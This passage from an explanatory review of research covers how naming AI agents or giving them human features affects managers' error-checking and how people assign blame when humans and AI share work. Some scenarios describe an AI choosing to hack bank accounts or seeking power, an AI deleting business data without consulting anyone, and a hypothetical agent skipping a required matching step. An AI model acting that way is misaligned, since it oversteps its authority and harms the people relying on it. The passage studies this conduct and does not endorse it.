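Testing whether the framing matters more at companies with agents on an org chart requires comparing its effect there with its effect elsewhere. The difference between the two effects is called an interaction. For F1, the interaction is −0.084, with a 95% range from about −0.16 to just under zero. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The interaction for escalation is the strongest, with a corresponding figure of about 0.4%. The interactions for accountability, including the manager's own share and the AI's, are significant only at the 10% level, which is awkward because the shift in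 felt accountability is supposed to explain the F1 and escalation results.

The formula also probably makes the effects look larger than a plain comparison would. To gain precision, it assumes that working at a company with agents on its chart changes the tool group's and the human group's answers by the same amount. The published averages suggest that the changes differ. In the tool group, managers kept 62 points of accountability at companies without agents on a chart and only 51 at companies with them, while the human group's figure hardly differed. Because the formula applies a single change to both groups, it estimates about 55 points for the tool group at companies with agents. The AI employee group at those companies kept about 46, which gives the drop of 9. Measured from the tool group's actual 51 points, the drop is about 5.

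By the same rough arithmetic, which ignores the study's statistical controls, the fall in F1 shrinks from about 7 points to 5, and the rise in escalation shrinks from 22 points to about 19. The pattern remains but is harder to distinguish from noise, especially for accountability.

Managers were randomly assigned an introduction, so the comparison between framings is fair within the subgroup whose companies have AI on the organizational chart. But managers weren't randomly assigned to companies, and the companies with AI on the chart are larger and more often in technology and finance. Something other than the chart, about these companies or the managers they employ, could explain why the framing mattered there.

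Wiles and colleagues looked for such explanations by replacing chart status with other characteristics, one at a time. Managers' responses to the framing did not differ by whether they used AI daily or worked in the technology industry. Company size made no difference to the effects on F1 or escalation, but the effect on accountability was, surprisingly, larger at smaller companies. At companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee framing raised the AI's share of accountability by 5.5 points, a statistically stronger result than the one in the subgroup, and lowered the manager's own share by nearly 6 points. Both shifts were close to zero at larger companies.

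Companies that list AI agents on their organizational chart tend to be large, so company size can't easily explain the subgroup result. But the shift in accountability evidently also occurs at companies that don't list them. At smaller companies, managers felt less accountable but the quality of their reviews didn't fall, so feeling less accountable doesn't automatically mean catching fewer errors.

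These checks test each rival explanation separately. A stricter analysis would consider chart status and, say, company size together to see which still predicts the result, but the draft doesn't report one. It also doesn't report a check for seniority, which matters because 43% of the managers in the subgroup were ordinary managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere. Ordinary managers have more people above them to pass a document to, and perhaps more practice in doing so.

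The subgroup's answers to the first survey also look a little odd. Its members were more likely to say that their company presents AI as a teammate, as expected, but also that it presents AI as a tool and that it discourages the use of AI. Large companies may well send mixed messages. Some of these managers may also tick "yes" more readily, which might make them quicker to say yes to a second review. This tendency alone wouldn't explain why the answer depended on the framing, since the tool group contained the same sort of people.

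### What the team planned in advance

When researchers can choose among many subgroups after seeing the data, one of them will often show an effect by luck. Registering the analysis beforehand guards against this. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the study's entry in a public registry of economics experiments, expected about 790 usable participants, close to the 813 in the final sample. The entry dates from January 6, 2026, three days before the main session opened. (The March draft gives January 2025, evidently a slip.)

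The public part of the entry says the team would balance the three groups by field, how often managers review others' work and how often they use AI. It doesn't mention charts. It lists error detection, escalation, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes as outcomes, but doesn't list accountability separately. Charts and accountability may both appear in the full analysis plan, which the registry releases only on request. In his account of the November version, Heil adds that the split by chart status was not the primary one in the plan.

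The public record doesn't show whether the researchers predicted the subgroup result, as the paper's theory section implies, or noticed it along the way. If they predicted it, a 3% chance of a fluke is respectable evidence. Otherwise, it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more managers from such companies.

### A name, a boss and six months on the job

Even if the subgroup result holds up, it doesn't isolate the effect of a name. The AI employee introduction differs from the tool introduction in at least five ways: it gives the software a name, calls it an employee, makes it a direct report, puts it on the organization chart and says it has been on the team for six months. The manager only recently started using the tool. Six months on the team suggests that the software has been reliable, so a sensible manager might check it less closely than a new tool, regardless of what either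 was called.

The introductions also differ on who did the work. In the tool version, "you used an AI tool" to draft the budgets, while in the other, ALEX-3 drafted them. A manager who keeps less accountability in the second case may be responding reasonably to being told that she had less to do with the work. Wiles and colleagues would reply that this difference belongs in the comparison, since calling software an employee turns its user into a supervisor. That is a fair description of all the changes together, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the reporting line, so a company can't use it to decide whether to keep the first and drop the second. Separating them would take more groups, such as one with a named tool and another with an unnamed agent that has a manager and a six-month record.

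The setting also limits the result. ALEX-3 existed for 20 minutes, the managers had never worked with it, and nobody would pay a penalty for a misread contract. In a real finance department, people would learn how often the agent makes mistakes. That knowledge might outweigh any effect of the label or, if the agent is usually right, add to it.

### Was the extra review unnecessary?

Matthew Kropp, who co-wrote the paper, criticized the extra escalation in an interview for Fortune, saying that people were "passing the buck" and creating "churn and excess overhead" for their organization (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). O'Donnell similarly writes that the extra escalation defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

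One of the paper's measures is evidence against this. A manager's decision counts as "aligned" if she requested a second review after catching few errors or declined one after catching most of them. In the tool group, 58% of decisions were aligned, not much better than chance. At companies with agents on an org chart, the AI employee framing raised alignment by about 17 points (the interaction is +0.20, significant at the 5% level). By this standard, managers at these companies made better decisions about escalation when they thought an AI employee had done the work. More of them requested a second review, and most of those who did seem to have needed it.

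This doesn't show that their judgment had improved. When most people miss more than half of the errors, almost any increase in escalation will raise alignment. Suppose 70 out of 100 managers caught fewer than half of the errors. If 50 of the 100 chose at random to escalate, half of the decisions would be aligned. If 72 did, still at random, 59% would be. The lower recall under the AI employee framing would also raise alignment, because it leaves more managers who ought to ask for help. But a second look at a document isn't "unnecessary" when the first reviewer has missed two out of three errors.

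The experiment stops before the second review, so it doesn't measure how many errors remain at the end, which is what a company would want to know. An illustration suggests that putting agents on the org chart could raise or lower that number. It starts with 100 errors at a company with agents on its chart and assumes that a second reviewer catches 37% of those left after the first review, the same rate as managers in the tool group.

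- With the tool, the first manager catches 37 errors and asks for a second review half the time, which adds about 12. Together they catch 49.
- With the AI employee, the first manager catches 30 and asks for a second review 72% of the time, which adds about 19. Together they also catch 49.

In that case the company gets documents of the same quality and pays for 22 more reviews per hundred. This resembles Kropp's complaint about overhead, though the extra reviews keep the quality up. If the second reviewer also relaxes when she sees ALEX-3's name and catches only 30% of what remains, the total caught with the AI employee falls to 45. If she assumes her colleague has already checked everything, it falls further.

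### From 187 managers to "more than 1,200"

The abstract of the March draft plainly states that the effects occur in the subgroup and that there is little evidence of them elsewhere. The summary in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), an announcement of a talk she gave in April, does the same. Accounts for a wider audience left out this qualification, including some from people close to the research.

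Three of the paper's four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's summary of the Harvard Business Review article by Kropp and colleagues cites "a study of more than 1,200 managers" in which managers found 18% fewer errors, felt 9 points less accountable and assigned 8 points more accountability to the AI. The summary doesn't mention the subgroup, but the 9 and the 8 are the subgroup's figures, since the averages for the full sample are 1.5 and 3. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a note about the study's coverage in the Wall Street Journal, also repeats the 18% without mentioning the subgroup.

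About 1,200 managers answered the first survey, but the analysis of the experiment covers 813, and the headline results concern fewer than 200 of those. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* overstates the number who took part by reporting that all 1,200 reviewed the documents.

Journalists then repeated the general claim that the summaries implied. Rogelberg reports that participants who reviewed the AI employee's work found fewer errors, took less responsibility and more often asked a colleague to check, as though this were true of the whole group. O'Donnell does the same with the 18% figure and the 44% relative rise in escalation, from 50% to 72%. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) says that only the label changed "and that was enough", then explains several paragraphs later that the differences across the full sample were small. HCAMag and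 Krass also open with a general claim, but both later state clearly where the effect was found.

Krass and SUCCESS describe the 16% as a fall in "monitoring intensity", which sounds like time or attention, but the researchers measured the accuracy of the reviews, and an attentive manager can still miss things. SUCCESS also takes the drop in requests from 98% to 45% between the two escalation questions as proof that people skip reviews that cost them something, and advises companies to make second reviews free. But the second question paid managers to ask for help if they had done badly, so the drop shows how many were willing to bet that they hadn't. Both figures also come from managers who had read about a tool, so the drop has nothing to do with AI employees.

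No result in the March draft comes to 18%. The paper's 16% is the fall in F1, 0.069 divided by 0.44, and F1 penalizes false alarms as well as missed errors. A claim that managers "caught fewer errors" should rest on recall, which fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. The 18% is probably the fall in recall from a slightly different version of the analysis, although BCG's summaries don't give the calculation. The paper makes the two measures easy to confuse by describing the fall in F1 as a fall in "error catching". Wiles's research page, *WORKS IN PROGRESS*, also gives 16%. Leaving out the subgroup matters far more than this discrepancy, because among all the managers in the experiment, those reviewing an AI employee's work caught less than 1% fewer errors.

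## Experiments that give machines names, voices and other human features

ALEX-3, the AI employee in the managers' experiment, received a name, a boss and a place on the organizational chart together, so nobody can tell how much the name mattered. Other experiments give a machine a name, a voice or a friendly manner but no position in an organization. Two older experiments of this kind seem to conflict. People blamed a self-driving car less when it had a persona, but angry customers gave worse ratings when a chatbot had one.

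### A self-driving car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to an ordinary car, a self-driving car or a self-driving car with a persona. In the plain self-driving car, an experimenter read a script explaining the features and what was about to happen. For the persona, the researchers named the same car Iris, referred to it as female and played recordings of a human voice following much the same script.

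After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. They rated Iris higher than the nameless self-driving car. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash to be clearly the other driver's fault and unavoidable, though one participant in the ordinary car avoided it.

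Participants with Iris stayed calmer in the crash than those in the nameless self-driving car, by a fairly large 0.68 standard deviations. The researchers measured calmness from changes in heart rate and from the ratings of 42 students, who watched videos and judged how startled each person looked. But the two groups' reports of how safe they felt and how willing they were to give up control didn't differ significantly. The claim that the persona increased trust therefore depends heavily on treating calmness as trust, and a pleasant voice might calm people without making them trust the car more.

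To measure blame, the researchers asked how responsible the car, its designers and the company behind it were, and how strongly each would deserve punishment (for the car, destruction) after a similar crash on a real road. They combined these six ratings into one score. Both self-driving cars drew more blame than the ordinary one, but Iris drew 0.44 standard deviations less than the nameless car. Waytz and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people hold a competent driver less responsible when someone else plainly caused the crash.

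The score combines blame for the car with blame for its makers, so it doesn't show whether the persona moved blame from one to the other, which is the main concern with an AI employee. It also leaves out the person at the wheel. The nearest thing to a measure of oversight was a video recording of where participants looked. Both self-driving groups looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time, so Iris evidently didn't make people stop watching the road, at least over a few minutes.

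### Angry customers and a chatbot called Jamie

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, began with records from a mobile phone company whose chatbot had a name, a cartoon portrait of a young woman and a profile page listing her likes and dislikes. Customers had rated 34,639 of the 461,689 chat sessions. Among customers who used angry words, those who called the bot by its name gave lower ratings than those who didn't, while among other customers the ratings hardly differed. Every customer saw the same bot, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of the persona. Angry customers who used the name may simply have been angrier than those who didn't.

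The researchers then ran four online experiments. Participants imagined needing help with a camera and chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and wrote in the first person. Both followed essentially the same script. Some participants first read a story about wasted time and a long wait on hold, designed to make them angry. The table shows the average ratings from participants who read the story.

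| Situation | What participants rated | Automated Customer Service Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 stars | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Question about a camera, answered vaguely | Opinion of the company, 1 to 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Same question, new participants | Willingness to buy, 1 to 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Same question, new participants | Opinion of the company, 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
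| Same question, after a warning not to expect too much | Opinion of the company, 1 to 7 | 4.25 | 4.32 |

Participants who read a calm story didn't penalize Jamie, and those who read a sad one preferred it, giving it 2.53 stars compared with 1.90 for the plain system. When the chatbot fully solved the problem, even angry participants thought equally well of the company whether the chatbot was Jamie or the plain system.

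Crolic and colleagues attribute the penalty to disappointed expectations. Before the chat, participants expected more help from Jamie than from the plain system (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards, the two groups rated the help about equally. A warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" removed the gap in opinions of the company, though judging by the averages, it seems to have done so partly by lowering those opinions among people who used the plain system. Several of these differences are only just statistically significant, so their true size is uncertain.

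The paper's main results concern satisfaction, opinions of the company and willingness to buy. None of these measures blame directly, despite the paper's title. The researchers treat low ratings as a kind of punishment, because earlier work found that angry people are quicker to hold others responsible. If that is right, giving the chatbot a name and a face did not protect the company from punishment.

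### Why a persona can reduce blame or increase it

In both studies, the persona made people think more highly of the machine's abilities. Whether people then judge the machine more leniently or more harshly probably depends on who caused the problem. Another driver hit Iris, and even a capable driver can do little to prevent that. Jamie didn't answer a customer's question, which looked worse to people who had expected more.

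Something similar could happen with Heath Ledger, the invented invoice agent. If the agent recommends paying a skilfully forged invoice, a manager who thinks of it as a capable clerk may excuse the mistake, since a good clerk might have missed the forgery too. But if the agent overlooks a plainly wrong price, she may judge it more harshly than she would nameless software.

This explanation links two studies that differ in many other ways, including what they measured. It is also incomplete, because calm customers also expected more of Jamie but didn't penalize it when it disappointed them. High expectations therefore seem to do harm only when combined with something else, such as anger.

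### Whether people check a friendly chatbot less

More recent experiments with language models have looked at reliance, which bears more directly on oversight. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, come closest to measuring what a reviewer does. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognize themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied at random which ones. Each participant had either a warm or a neutral chatbot and could look up anything they liked. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants to report whether they had checked.

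The chatbot's warmth didn't change how much people checked its answers. Some participants always checked and others never did, mostly because of attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots. But when the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Participants' accuracy didn't differ noticeably between the two versions, perhaps because people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong answer.

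The same thing would be hard to notice in a finance department. A company that counted how often its managers opened the linked documents would see no change, even though they were accepting more of the agent's mistakes. However, the experiment gave people little reason to be careful, because they earned £0.10 for each question they answered and a mistake about dolphins would harm nobody.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of a humanlike voice on how people responded to AI advice. In the experiment, 81 people, mostly under 35 and many from the researchers' wider circles, chose a diagnosis for patients described in short texts. They then heard scripted AI advice that agreed or disagreed with their choice, and chose again. The humanlike voice had audible breaths and hesitations, while the other was flat and lower in pitch. Participants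 changed their diagnosis 46% of the time when the advice contradicted them and 1% of the time when it agreed. The voice made no significant difference to how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took.

The results make a large effect on confidence unlikely. On a seven-point scale, agreement raised confidence by about one point more than disagreement did, and this gap differed between the voices by only 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. The estimate for changes of diagnosis is far less precise, so the voice may have had some effect on those. The researchers, who aren't doctors, didn't decide which diagnoses were correct, so the experiment can't show whether either voice made people worse at spotting bad advice.

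*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 2,400 people in six countries. Participants chatted with a chatbot for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a local first name (Alex in English), a human emoji, an informal style, varying reply times and a warm manner. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants then played a game with a real incentive, choosing how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

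Participants entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both chatbots, and the sample was large enough to make a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations unlikely. They sent more messages to the humanlike chatbot. The effects may have differed between countries. Some humanlike versions raised reported trust among Brazilian participants and lowered it among Japanese participants, but each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers present these comparisons as exploratory.

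### Seeming human and seeming competent

In the six-country experiment, the humanlike chatbot seemed more human to participants but no more intelligent or competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is why participants didn't trust it more. The voice experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues fits that explanation, because people thought the voice that breathed and hesitated was warmer and more trustworthy but not more competent. By contrast, the car named Iris seemed smarter than the nameless car, and customers expected Jamie to be more effective than the plain system.

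In a study described by Freire and colleagues, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked people what mental capacities they thought ChatGPT had. People who thought it had more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who thought it had more feelings were slightly less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that the beliefs changed what people did.

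If perceived competence is what matters, a title like "senior accounts payable specialist" could have more effect than a first name or a cartoon face on how carefully a manager checks an agent's work. Yazan and colleagues' experiment does not fit this idea well, because people accepted more wrong answers from the warm chatbot, and warmth suggests kindness rather than skill.

How people respond to a humanlike machine may also depend on their expertise. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested eight versions of a financial chatbot on 1,256 people, varying its name, photograph and writing style. Among people with little financial knowledge, those who found the chatbot more humanlike had more confidence in its ability and so saw less risk in following its advice, while more knowledgeable people who found it more humanlike saw more risk.

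A finance manager presumably resembles the knowledgeable group, so a persona might make her more wary. But this analysis compares people by how humanlike they found the chatbot, not by which version they received, so some other difference between them could explain both that impression and their sense of risk. Reani and colleagues also measured trust and perceived risk, not whether anyone checked the advice.

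In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled what the machine said and changed only its manner. In a real product, a humanlike manner can change the answers too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer on questions that test general knowledge, medical reasoning and resistance to common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warmer versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. A company that chose a warmer agent might therefore have more errors to catch and reviewers more willing to accept them.

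### From a humanlike machine to a responsible one

Freire and colleagues argue that treating an AI system as an autonomous agent tempts people to blame or praise the system instead of the humans behind it. After a crash, people may talk about a self-driving car's poor judgment, although its developers, the company or the operators are responsible. In an organization, saying "the AI decided" can hide the decisions of the people who bought, configured and deployed the system. In the extreme case, companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

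This argument requires that human features make people see a machine as more humanlike, and that people who see it this way then hold the humans less responsible. The experiments support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. But Iris's persona lowered a score that combined blame for the car with blame for its makers, and Jamie's persona lowered people's opinions of the company, so neither experiment shows that a persona shifts blame from a company to its machine.

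Freire and colleagues acknowledge that little of the evidence in the review is causal. Few of the studies directly vary how humanlike a system seems, and many are short tasks or one-time surveys. The researchers add that nobody has yet established whether humanlike design makes people hand over more of their thinking in the long run.

In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. Faulty advice made people less accurate than they were with no assistant, and consulting the assistant made them more confident even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human features contribute to these effects.

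Freire and colleagues want experiments that vary specific human features, and long-term studies in realistic settings. Varying one feature at a time would be especially useful for companies, since most existing experiments change several at once. In one of the camera experiments, Crolic and colleagues also tried Jamie without a face. Angry participants' opinion of the company fell between those with the plain system and with the full persona, and wasn't significantly different from either.

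Freire and colleagues also report results that suggest the effects of human features don't simply add up. Park and colleagues found that empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly labeled as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Cohn and colleagues found that changing "the system" to "I" didn't make an AI seem more human overall. All this is weak evidence that a human name alone changes how people treat a machine.

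### Customers and passengers have nothing to sign

A customer chatting with Jamie wants help with a camera and has no duty to find Jamie's mistakes. People answering questions about dolphins could check the answers but didn't have to. Participants in the simulator could watch the road, but that couldn't prevent the crash. By contrast, a manager who approves invoices has a duty to find errors, usually knows the subject, may work with the same agent for months and puts her own name on the approval.

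These differences could weaken or strengthen a persona's effect. A manager whose company requires her to open every purchase order may do so whatever the agent is called. If the company lets her decide whether to open them, a persona could do more damage in her job than in a quiz, because the company relies on her check.

Unlike a customer, a manager who approved a bad invoice shares responsibility for the failure, so it is convenient for her to say "Heath Ledger missed it." Customers who gave Jamie a bad rating weren't excusing themselves, because Jamie's failure was never their fault. Experiments on customers therefore can't show how strong the temptation to shift blame is, or whether a human name increases it.

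## Experiments on who is blamed when people and AI share the work

A manager who approves an AI agent's work takes on some responsibility for it. If the work harms someone, other people have to decide how much of the fault is hers and how much, if any, is the agent's. Three groups of researchers studied decisions like this in 2026. Their experiments gave the AI no human name or position on an organizational chart, so they can't show how either affects blame. They do show how people divide blame when the AI has neither.

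Some results seem to contradict the experiment in which managers at certain companies gave part of the accountability to ALEX-3. People who read about a bank's lending mistake held the human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI.

### A lending mistake with two possible culprits

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read that a bank had paired an employee with either a human colleague or "an Artificial Intelligence system". The pair checked loan applicants' identity documents and payslips and decided how much to lend. An audit later found the pair responsible for a mistake but did not indicate which of the two had made it.

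Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else. They divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee). The table shows the employee's average share.

| Participants | Mistake | Who the employee was | Share beside a human | Share beside an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
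| 602, in two versions | Falsified client finances | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 296 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 601, in two versions | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

In every comparison, the employee's share of the blame was higher when they worked with an AI, by 7 to 13 points. (The largest gap is 14 points in the paper's overview but 13 in its detailed results.) The gap hardly depended on how serious the mistake was. Wrong file numbers, which only made another team work overtime, produced about the same gap as falsified finances.

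In the first experiment, participants took more of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human, but on average still slightly less than half. Most people left the slider fairly near the middle when both members of the pair were human, but answers spread much more widely when one was an AI. In the first experiment, the spread was so wide that many participants must have put most of the responsibility on the AI.

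Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people took more responsibility on themselves, because people usually prefer to excuse themselves. Participants did show that preference in the last experiment, where they assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less than they assigned to a stranger called Jo. The gap was about the same with a human and an AI teammate. But the loan was imaginary, so participants faced no consequences for accepting blame. Dong and Bocian, whom Nyilasy and colleagues cite, found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI when they themselves transgress, but not when other people do.

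### Does the AI seem less free?

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each member of the pair seems to plan the work and make decisions without consulting anyone. People may see an AI as following instructions within limits set by others. If so, its human teammate looks like the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision.

The researchers tested this in the experiment with 602 people by adding six more sliders, on which participants rated which member had more freedom. The average was about 53 with two humans, which is close to equal, and about 71 in the human's favor with a human and an AI. Participants who saw the human as freer also held the human more responsible. The researchers calculated that this difference in perceived freedom accounts for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the human's share of responsibility in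 that experiment.

Even the 5 points are uncertain. Participants answered the autonomy questions after dividing the responsibility, so some may have adjusted their view of who was free so that it fit the division they had just made. Both sets of questions also used the same kind of slider between the same two parties, which tends to make answers agree.

The researchers tested two other explanations and found little support for either. One was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, and they take responsibility for mistakes to feel that they matter. But participants with an AI teammate did not report a significantly greater threat to their self-worth, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility.

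The other was mind perception. Participants rated the AI lower than a human colleague on telling right from wrong, understanding feelings, remembering and planning, but these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility. This is a little surprising because Gray and colleagues had found that judgments about punishment were closely correlated with a character's apparent ability to plan and control itself. The later experiment combined planning and understanding feelings in a single score, which may have hidden a link between planning alone and responsibility.

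The gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that some participants thought it pointless to punish software. In three of the four experiments, one of the slider questions was who should take most of the punishment, and these participants would move that slider toward the human whoever they thought was at fault. The first experiment had no punishment question and produced the smallest gap, 7 points. When the researchers repeated its discrimination story with the punishment question added, the gap was 10 points for participants who imagined being the employee, although the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

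All four experiments used imagined lending decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, so readers can't check which analyses were planned. The slider split blame between only the AI and the employee, so any blame taken from the AI had to go to the employee. Participants couldn't blame the bank's leaders for buying the system or the vendor for building it badly.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the result might reverse if people thought the AI had broad delegated authority. This matters for AI employees because a company that gives an AI a job title and a list of duties is telling people that it has delegated something to the AI.

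### When the AI chooses how to do the job

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) directly varied how much freedom the AI had. They asked people in the United Kingdom and the United States about a person and an AI whose combined actions lead to someone's bank account being hacked. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

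About 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. In the first, a user orders the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the AI obeys. Participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. In the second, the user asks the AI only to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking. Participants gave the user 50 points and the AI 74. In the third, the AI also sets its own goal of gaining power, and the ratings were almost the same as in the second.

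People evidently cared whether the AI had chosen the method, but whether it had also chosen the goal made little difference. This is more direct evidence that autonomy affects blame than the slider ratings are, because the researchers changed what the AI could decide instead of asking participants for their impressions. But the user's conduct also changed. Ordering a crime is worse than asking for money, which probably explains much of the fall in the user's blame. It is a weaker explanation for the rise in the AI's blame.

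Another 160 people read versions with the roles swapped, in which an AI instructs a human. The table shows their average blame ratings next to the earlier ones.

| Story | Blame for the one giving the instruction | Blame for the one doing the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders AI to hack | Human 87 | AI 47 |
| AI orders human to hack | AI 57 | Human 87 |
| Human asks AI to make money, AI chooses hacking | Human 50 | AI 74 |
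| AI asks human to make money, human chooses hacking | AI 26 | Human 94 |

For the same conduct, people blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI. When one party ordered the other to hack, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. But when the hacking was the idea of the party that carried it out, people blamed that party more, even if it was the AI. People seem to hold humans to a stricter standard without excusing an AI that acts on its own initiative.

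The researchers recruited the readers of the original and swapped stories separately, which weakens the comparison between the two. The swapped stories are also strange. Readers may have wondered why a person would obey an AI that ordered them to rob a bank, and blamed the person more for obeying.

Both patterns could apply to the invoice agent Heath Ledger. If a manager tells the agent to pay an invoice that has no purchase order, and the invoice turns out to be fake, the first story suggests that her colleagues would mostly blame her. If she instead asks it to clear the backlog by Friday, and the agent decides to skip the matching step, they might blame the agent more than her, although she remains the formal approver. However, Carro and Lagnado's stories involve a deliberate crime, and people may judge a careless payment differently.

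In a further experiment, the researchers described the same AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had acted no differently. When the user had ordered the hacking, it made little difference. Again, the groups compared were recruited separately. If the effect holds in offices, a company that lists three agents for a task on its organization chart instead of one could make the responsible manager look less important.

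Unlike the lending experiments, Carro and Lagnado's study gave participants a third party to consider, the company that developed the AI. In one version of the story where the user orders the hacking, the developer had learned from its own security tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave that developer 78 points of blame, despite its distance from the crime.

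### Where the AI's share goes when nobody can collect it

An injured person can't sue an AI system or collect money from it, so a court has to attribute any fault people see in the AI to a person or company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment on who is held responsible for that fault, with 199 people in the United States acting as jurors.

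Each juror considered two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business data by an AI system. The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on whether a party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party's actions, and whether the party could have foreseen the harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI (the "deployer"), the person who used it, and the AI system.

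Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors assigned it some fault in 97 of 389 individual verdicts (25%). They did so in almost 40% of verdicts on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, but only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote the first two cases so that the deployer helped cause the harm, and the other two so that it didn't. Some jurors may therefore have divided one company's failure between the company and its product. Others clearly saw the AI as a separate culprit. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately.

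The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. In the manuscript case, where an editor had put an author's unpublished book into an AI system, three jurors who had first given identical verdicts gave very different ones the second time.

| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
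|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second verdict | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Juror B, second verdict | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| Juror C, second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

Juror A gave the AI's 15 points of fault to the deployer. Juror B divided them among the deployer, the user and the victim in proportion to the fault each already had. Juror C gave the victim 15 more points and the user 10 more, but gave the deployer 10 fewer than when the AI could share the blame.

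Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. Their absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over everything the AI had:

absolute leakage = AI's first share − increase in the deployer's share

This gives 15 − 15 = 0 points for Juror A, 15 − 7 = 8 for Juror B, and 15 − (−10) = 25 for Juror C.

The proportional measure asks only whether the juror changed the balance among the three remaining parties. Without the AI, their first shares add up to 85%, so scaling them up to 100% gives the victim 10/85 (11.8%), the deployer 40/85 (47.1%) and the user 35/85 (41.2%). The measure compares the deployer's second share with that benchmark:

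proportional leakage = deployer's scaled-up share − deployer's second share

Juror B's result is almost exactly zero, so the 8 points of absolute leakage came entirely from scaling up. Juror C's is 17.1 points (47.1 − 30). Juror A's is negative because the deployer took more than its proportional share.

Not counting very small changes, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%) by the absolute measure, and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional measure. The proportional measure excludes two verdicts that had given the AI 100% of the fault, because no one else had a share of the fault to scale up. By both measures, blame leaked to the user alone somewhat more often than to the victim alone.

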